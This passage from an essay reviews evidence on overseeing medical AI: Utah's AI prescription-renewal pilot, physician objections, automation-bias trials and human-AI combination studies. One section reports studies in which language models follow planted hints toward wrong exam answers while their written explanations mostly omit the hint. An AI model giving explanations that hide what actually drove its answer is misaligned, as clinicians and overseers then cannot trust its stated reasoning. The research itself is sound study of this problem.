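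About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and allows one extension of up to 12 more, so under those terms the pilot needed an extension to continue past October 2026. Utah has meanwhile been adding other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state has also authorized an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

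### The physicians' reply

Utah's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot stopped. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because doses need adjusting, new drugs interact with old ones and treatments stop working. Without that reassessment, a patient could spend months or years on an outdated treatment. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was already reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later ones. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

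The American College of Physicians (2026) made a more detailed case in a June letter to the board. It pointed out that physicians sometimes discover that a patient is getting worse when they handle a refill request. It also argued that agreement between the software and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. The College opposes any move to autonomous renewals until there are independent, peer-reviewed studies in representative patients, including of whether the system misses important problems or wrongly denies refills.

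The College is therefore asking for better outcome evidence, so its position is closer to that of the pilot's supporters than the tone of the dispute suggests. The Texas Medical Association's ban on independent prescribing by AI is not conditional on such evidence.

In its memorandum, the state partly concedes the physicians' point about information. Emergency doctors prescribe without full records, but they can examine the patient. In chronic disease, the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit, and the state admits that neither a pharmacy record nor one AI conversation reliably shows this. Still, a patient whose clinic approves refills from a queue may get no better check. A comparison of Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way would settle this, but neither side has produced one yet.

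In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful but warns of scope creep, in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects to replacing physicians in general. He told Owens that he doubts people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people would agree, but treating chest pain is very different from renewing a stable patient's prescription. Whyte also argues that AI may perform a diagnostic test, but that performing a test isn't the practice of medicine, which he calls an art. That distinction could support supervising AI without reviewing every case, because if a task isn't the practice of medicine, it is less obvious why a physician has to approve each result.

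### Does AI need a license?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association took the position that AI cannot hold a physician's license. In a press release that month, it drew "a clear line" between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine.

Other proposals would borrow from physician licensing without making AI a physician. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Health Affairs* that medicine needs common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practice, much as it once standardized doctors' training. In a discussion paper, the FDA considers assessing generative AI devices somewhat as physicians are assessed.

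A permit for one version of a system to do one task for certain patients would make more sense for AI than a physician's license. A physician's license is broad because the holder has years of general training, and a board can discipline the holder. Software that renews statins well may manage heart failure badly, and revoking its license wouldn't compensate an injured patient. A narrow permit wouldn't conflict with the AMA's November position, and the conditions the AMA set for autonomous tools in June and October allow for something similar.

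### Autonomous eye screening

The United States has a precedent for such a permit. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that checks people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. The software then recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the images first.

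The FDA authorized IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, after Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an independent reading center that used more detailed images. Sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 91%, both above targets set in advance. The software missed roughly 13 of every 100 patients who had the disease at the level it is designed to detect. The FDA accepted this known rate of error in order to screen people who might otherwise not see an eye specialist.

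IDx-DR had to show its accuracy before it worked alone, whereas Utah is collecting evidence on Doctronic's software as it gradually withdraws the physicians from the pilot. The IDx-DR trial also checked the software against an independent diagnosis for each patient, while Utah's main measure so far is whether Doctronic's physicians agree with the company's software. A specialist who sees a patient flagged by IDx-DR can correct a false alarm, but a patient whose prescription Doctronic's software wrongly renews receives the drug.

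These differences mean that eye screening is a precedent for letting AI work alone after a successful trial, and Utah hasn't had such a trial. The differences don't show that autonomous renewal is unsafe.

### How closely to watch

Physicians can supervise a conversation between AI and a patient while it happens, after it ends or only in a sample of cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used live supervision, the closest of the three. The study tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, with 100 adults who had upcoming urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE took each patient's history by text and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit.

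A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen and had to interrupt if somebody was in immediate danger, AMIE caused the patient serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No one needed to interrupt. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its top three included it for 75%. In blinded ratings, AMIE's treatment plans were about as appropriate and safe as those of the primary care providers, but less practical and less cost-effective.

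AMIE may have made mistakes even though there were no interruptions. The supervising physicians could correct errors when they spoke to each patient afterwards, and the patient's own clinician had the transcript before the visit. The study also left out pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. This supervision is a sensible way to try out a new system, but it takes more of physicians' time than an ordinary appointment, so it can't solve a physician shortage.

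In Utah's first phase, physicians approve the result after the conversation. This takes less time, and they can still stop a wrong renewal from reaching the pharmacy. But unless they contact the patient, they can't ask a question that the software left out or see the patient hesitate.

The coaching tool that Scult and colleagues describe relies on sampling. Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, offers it to clients between therapy sessions, and they had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months. Clinicians wrote its instructions and tests, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. A second language model checks each conversation as it happens for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious one, it pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist.

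Another model scores every conversation afterwards, and clinicians read a selection. They prioritize safety alerts, read low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often, and add a random sample of the rest. Their reviews led to corrections to the tool, which had been unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis services and taking clients' side in quarrels with other people.

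Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations the scoring model had rated poorly as in the others. The ratings help clinicians decide what to read, but most of the problems could still be in the other conversations. Suppose the model flags 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 8% of those are poor, compared with 2% of the rest. There would then be 400 poor conversations in the flagged group and 1,900 in the unflagged group. Clinicians who read only the flagged conversations would miss most of the poor ones, so the random sample is essential.

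Scult and colleagues show that a company can run this kind of supervision at scale, and that it finds faults worth fixing. They don't report how many conversations the clinicians read or how many clients were harmed. All five authors work for Grow Therapy, advise it or collaborate with it. Errors in coaching are also less dangerous than errors in prescribing, because each client already has a therapist and the tool gives no treatment.

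### What 250 clean cases can show

If physicians review Doctronic's first 250 patients and find no serious errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious errors is no higher than about 1.2%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 250 cases are clean is (1 − *p*)^250. That chance is almost zero at a rate of 5% and 78% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. At about 1.2%, it is 5%, which is the usual cutoff for 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same limit.

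| Clean cases reviewed | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious errors per million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the size of the AMIE study) | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 (Utah's first phase) | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 (Utah's first two phases) | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But Utah can't tell from 250 cases without a serious error whether the system would make none or 12,000 in a million renewals. Ordinary renewals contain errors too, so Utah would also need to know their error rate to judge whether the system is safer.

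The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 2.4%. It assumes that the first patients resemble later ones, although early users chose to try an AI service and may be younger or healthier. The result applies only to the version of the software those patients used. Incident reports from Utah's first phase provide even less evidence, because a physician checks each renewal before the patient gets the drug. If no patients are harmed, the physician may have caught the software's errors, so the cases in which the two disagreed are more informative.

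Sampling in the third phase would eventually cover far more cases. A 5% sample of a million renewals is 50,000, and if all of those were clean, the limit would fall to about 60 serious errors per million. But if the million renewals contained 20 serious errors, the reviewers would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Even when they did find one, the patient would usually have been taking the drug for some time.

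Rare harms are hardest to find when they affect a small group. The first 250 patients, spread over about 190 drugs, average little more than one patient per drug. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 takes a particular heart drug and the software wrongly renews it for a fifth of them. A million renewals would include 200 of these errors, but the first phase would have only about a 5% chance of including even one. Utah's AI office proposed removing flecainide without waiting for such a case, because members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, who already knew the drug was dangerous, had raised concerns.

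## Whether explanations help physicians catch AI errors

People who want physicians to understand an AI system's analysis expect that a physician who sees bad reasons will reject the output, as the emergency doctor might in the sepsis case. Researchers can test this by giving physicians deliberately wrong AI advice, showing some of them an explanation, and counting how many follow the advice anyway.

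### How often physicians follow wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

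These drops probably overstate the harm, because the higher figures come from mammograms where a correct suggestion may have helped the radiologists. Radiologists would also lose trust fairly quickly in a real product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. Still, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides a cleaner comparison, because the same nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed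 at 19. The newer work therefore supports the earlier finding that inexperienced readers are easily swayed, but the evidence on experts is less clear, and each group gave only 30 ratings of these scans.

A physician can read an image correctly and still act on an AI error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents sometimes put a breast image in the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. A hospital that audited only the category would miss these errors.

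Physicians trained in how AI fails can still be misled by its errors. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

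Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both scores average all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Scores fell this much even though all the physicians had taken the course. The course may have made the drop smaller, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

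### Biased AI, with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether a better explanation would help, which the results above don't show. The study's 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing, and judged whether each patient's was caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or some combination.

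The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the AI was an ordinary model. For the other three, the researchers had biased it to make systematic errors. Half of the clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, while the other half also saw an image-based explanation highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
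|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Each figure with AI is the baseline plus or minus the researchers' estimated change. Biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations raised it by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the true effect could well be zero. Explanations could also be useful, but even a 7-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

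According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Colored bones on an X-ray gave clinicians a clue that the model was detecting the patient's age instead of pneumonia. Amann and colleagues hoped explanations would expose this kind of systematic error.

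The sepsis triage display lists heart rate in words with a zero beside it, whereas a clinician looking at a colored X-ray has to work out what the color over a bone means. The failure could therefore be specific to color overlays rather than common to explanations generally.

### What a heatmap shows

Suppose a patient's chest X-ray has a white patch at the bottom of the right lung, and a neural network gives it a pneumonia score of 0.80. A second program then measures how much the score depends on each part of the image and colors the image accordingly. One simple method is to cover a small square of the image and run the network again to see how the score changes. If covering the shoulder leaves the score at 0.80, the shoulder gets no color. If covering the white patch lowers the score to 0.20, the patch turns red. Other methods calculate the effect of tiny changes in pixel brightness instead,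 but they produce a similar picture.

The red area shows which part of the image affected the score, but not how the network classified it. If the white patch is actually fluid caused by heart failure, the pneumonia diagnosis is wrong, but the heatmap is still red where a radiologist would look, because the patch is the abnormal part of the image. The network might also give a heart failure score of 0.60, which falls to 0.15 when the program covers the same patch. The heatmaps for pneumonia and heart failure would then look almost identical. A physician can learn from the heatmap that the network found the abnormality, but not whether it chose the right disease.

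A heatmap is more informative when it marks the wrong place, such as a bone or a label in the corner of the image. Jabbour and colleagues tested this kind of error in 2023, so their clinicians had a fairly good chance to benefit from the heatmaps.

Newer evidence on heatmaps is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

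Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Senoner and coauthors in which experts who saw heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. An oversight standard focused on understanding depends on explanations having this effect.

How much an explanation helps also depends on its type. *Care to Explain?*, a 2024 experiment with 220 physicians, compared explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own chest X-ray with explanations based on typical examples. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that physicians in the experiment who saw the first type were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice. Being more receptive helps only when the advice is correct.

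Some of this conflict may come from differences between tasks. A marked spot gives the radiologist something definite to check when the question is whether a scan contains a nodule, but it adds very little when the question is which of three diseases caused a white patch that everyone can see.

### Why written reasons may not be the real ones

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which can describe what a heatmap only highlights, such as a white patch that looks like fluid. But a language model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can produce plausible medical reasons for pneumonia whatever led it to that answer. If it gives the answer first, the reasons that follow can't have caused it. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the answer, since each new word depends on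 the earlier ones, but the answer may still depend mostly on something else.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A model can give a correct diagnosis with a medically sound but unfaithful explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the early evidence. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could steer models' answers with cues that the explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar after-the-fact reasoning in 2025 without planting any cues, at rates that varied widely between models.

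*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test in medicine. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 exam questions with a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it about as often as the others did.

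This is strong evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers knew what had changed the answers. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might have the same effect in a hospital, although Afolabi and colleagues tested only blunt hints. A pattern in the position of the correct answers had misled models in the 2023 work, but it made almost no difference to these three models.

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model link every step of its reasoning to a quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

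In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether AI answers depended on the medical concepts cited to support them, using six models and 150 questions. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini's answer was based on DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts in support. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. Across all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary, meaning that the answer changed when they were removed.

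These percentages are less alarming than they look. If four findings point to the same disease, a careful physician would keep the diagnosis after losing any one of them, and all four would still be genuine reasons. Such redundancy could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts were necessary less often for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). The correct answers may have tended to have more evidence behind them. Afolabi and colleagues likewise treat their 10% as a lower bound. Redundant evidence doesn't affect the hint experiment.

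Developers have since released newer models, whose explanations may be more faithful. But a physician can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since an unfaithful one can be just as well written.

### Do physicians check the reasons?

An explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis could still be useful, because a physician can judge it as an argument about the patient. If the explanation cites a newborn's heart defect as evidence of DiGeorge syndrome, the physician can check whether the newborn has the defect and whether heart defects suggest the syndrome.

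Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report the best recent result for this view. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some had no AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a ranked list of five possibilities with a short justification for each. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, and by 7.2 points compared with little or no explanation.

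Spitzer and colleagues' data give little support for their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice and 30.6% of the plain advice. The gain in accuracy came mainly from radiologists accepting correct advice more often, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). Step-by-step reasoning still did better in one analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so the gain was probably real.

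The radiologists may not have checked GPT-4's reasoning very closely. When it gave a correct diagnosis, they followed it 94.0% of the time if its step-by-step reasoning was faulty, compared with 90.8% if the reasoning was sound. Close checking should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis when the reasoning was faulty.

The ranked list did worst. Radiologists followed it 80% of the time when both its first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. This result raises doubts about the FDA's 2022 guidance, which favored lists over single recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing a list of five diagnoses makes people less likely to think of a sixth.

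The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's decisions because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at overriding its errors. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance and explanations added no further benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reaches a similar conclusion about clinicians: almost every type of explanation changes how much weight they give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It makes an exception for expertise, citing dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced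 physicians resisted wrong advice better.

### Citations

A citation differs from other explanations because the physician can open the source and read it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

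The interesting cases are those in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both:

| | CORA right, physician wrong at first | CORA wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a passage supported CORA | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer | 15 of 23 gave up the right answer |
| Physician thought no passage supported CORA | 17 of 50 switched to the right answer | 2 of 25 gave up the right answer |

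Physicians resisted 92% of CORA's wrong answers when no passage seemed to support the answer, but only 35% when one did. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk because a passage about the right disease or drug can make an unproven answer look proven.

However, physicians had good reason to defer when a passage seemed to support CORA, because CORA was right in 121 of these 144 disagreements. Their resistance in the second row also led them to reject 33 of 50 correct answers. Citations seem to have made them more willing to change their minds, which helped on average because CORA was usually right.

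The results on resisting wrong answers also come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive. A physician who already found a wrong answer tempting may have read its passage more generously. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show whether CORA's answers would have helped as much without them.

These citations are close to what the AMA asked for in its June 2026 policy on decision support. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that showing them will improve physicians' answers overall, but don't support relying on them as a safeguard when the software is wrong. The researchers recommend testing systems that indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

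### Telling physicians when to be suspicious

Some remedies rate how far a physician should trust a particular output, without giving reasons. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the 2025 trial. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

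Physicians who saw these signals, which contained no medical reasons, scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the drop that errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and aren't strictly comparable.

The method depends on other models recognizing the error. They may spot an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer more easily than one they would make themselves. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time while citing largely different concepts, and they warn against treating agreement as proof. A green light on an error that all the models share could make physicians less likely to catch it.

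Another remedy is to hide doubtful predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. For conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. When they instead saw a notice that the decision was left to them, they chose correctly 55% of the time.

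Clinicians treated 40% of the patients who didn't need treatment when they worked without AI, and 55% when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions brought this back down to 41%. But it didn't stop clinicians from missing patients who did need treatment. They missed 31% of these patients without AI, 41% with the wrong predictions and 42% with the predictions hidden. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. All of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this, so a short instruction evidently wasn't enough to prevent this mistake.

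The researchers also gave this remedy an advantage that no hospital would have, because they used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong and would miss some.

Experience with AI may help more than instruction. The 78 clinicians who had used decision support before recovered all their lost accuracy when the predictions were hidden, while the others recovered a quarter of it. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

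Interfaces can also make people think before they accept an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces overreliance but takes more effort. A radiologist with forty scans waiting may not be able to make that effort for each one, so cognitive forcing would suit a few high-risk decisions better than a whole reading list.

### What physicians need to understand

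Of the four kinds of understanding, knowledge of the AI's tested performance has the best support, especially when physicians receive it as a warning about the case at hand. The main evidence is one trial with 72 physicians, which didn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. An accuracy figure in a manual might help much less.

Only indirect evidence suggests that knowing a tool's intended use and inputs helps physicians catch its errors. A hospital that knew the biased model misjudged patients over 80 could have told clinicians to ignore it for those patients. None of these experiments tested such a warning, but a busy clinician could follow one with less effort than it takes to interpret a heatmap that highlights a bone.

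Explaining an individual AI output helps physicians accept good advice more reliably than it helps them reject bad advice. This is useful if the system is usually right, but it isn't the protection that a standard focused on understanding is meant to provide. That protection may also be weakest for the physicians who want it most, those with less experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports a 2023 finding by Gaube and coauthors that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, but in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, wrong advice also misled inexperienced readers the most.

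None of these experiments showed physicians the internal mechanism, so they offer no support for requiring physicians to know it.

The sepsis case is still a plausible exception, where the AI's stated reasons could help physicians catch errors, because checking one named input against one known fact is much easier than judging a heatmap or a page of fluent argument. Researchers could test this with patients whose medication hides a warning sign. A licensing board that asks physicians for a reasonable interpretation of the AI's output, as the FSMB does, should expect some of them to repeat the explanation on the screen, even when the output is wrong.

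## What physician review adds in practice

Explanations do little to help physicians catch AI errors, but physicians can also catch them by reaching a different answer independently. To test whether requiring physicians to review AI output makes care safer, researchers need to compare physicians and AI together with the AI alone. Most trials of medical AI instead compare physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying a tool. If physicians and AI together do worse than the AI alone, the review is doing harm, at least on whatever the researchers measured.

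### When the AI is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many of the experiments were not about medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of people alone or AI alone.

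How well people and AI did together depended on which was better alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73% alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and the AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

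In more than 95% of the systems examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement most physician oversight rules require. If medicine follows the same pattern, physician review will improve accuracy where physicians are still better than the AI and reduce it where they aren't. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one tool.

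*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports the largest medical experiment of this kind. In it, 227 professional radiologists read stored chest X-rays of real patients, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the participants. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

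The radiologists had something to add. The AI saw only the X-ray, and radiologists who also saw the clinical history came about 4% closer to the experts' answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have scored 0.88.

The radiologists fell short of this because they gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A faint shadow raises the radiologist's estimate to 60%, and the AI, responding to the same shadow, also gives 60%. If the two estimates were independent, together they would justify an estimate of 69%. But both are based on the same shadow, so the right estimate is still 60%.

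Agarwal and colleagues show that AI predictions would still help if the first mistake were the only one, but that the second can make them harmful. In the experiment, predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure.

A physician who moves partway towards every AI prediction will move too little when the AI is right and too far when it is wrong. This could explain why physicians underused AI predictions in some experiments and followed planted wrong advice in others. In both kinds of experiment, physicians had trouble telling which predictions to trust.

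### Written cases

Language models have produced more lopsided results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

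The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem with a version of GPT-4 set up to work with physicians. It gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. Seventy physicians used it on the same six cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the assisted physicians' scores. Better design therefore closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but physicians working with the AI still did not outperform the AI alone.

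A newer system for rare diseases shows a wider gap. *RareLens* (2026) counts a case as a full success only if every stage goes right.

| | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, the same six cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| *RareLens*, rare diseases | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

In the rare disease evaluation, physicians with AI did far better than physicians without it, but they still failed on more than half of the cases the AI got right alone. The right answer in a rare disease case often looks wrong at first, which may be why physicians rejected it.

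Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled ten studies and likewise found that physicians with a language model did not consistently do better than the model alone. The evidence was limited, and only two of the studies supplied the combined scores for diagnosis and management, which rose by about 5 percentage points with AI.

Written cases favor the AI because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what belongs in the summary, which is much of a physician's work. The scoring may also favor it. Goh and colleagues, whose scoring system Everett and colleagues reused, awarded points for each plausible diagnosis and for the findings for and against it, so a model that writes complete lists will do well even where the extra items wouldn't change the patient's care. Goh and colleagues warn against reading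 their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight.

### Real patients

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 22.7% of them used real patient data, and just 19 were prospective randomized trials, according to *Large Language Model Evidence Gaps in Clinical Medicine* (2026).

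Simulated consultations are closer to practice because the physician has to gather the information. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

Some of the best evidence from routine patient care comes from colonoscopy. The software analyzes the colonoscopy video and marks possible polyps, and the physician decides which to remove. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the physician finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). A Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a rate of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. Physicians using AI did not remove significantly more harmless tissue,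 which suggests that they filtered out most of the software's false alarms.

That is a real contribution from the physician, but the trial couldn't test AI alone because somebody has to steer the camera. The Swedish mammography trial and the Kenyan trials had no AI-alone group either. Live trials therefore show that AI can help physicians find disease or make better decisions, but not how much physicians improve on the AI. The studies that measure this mostly use written cases or stored images.

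### Why the errors have to differ

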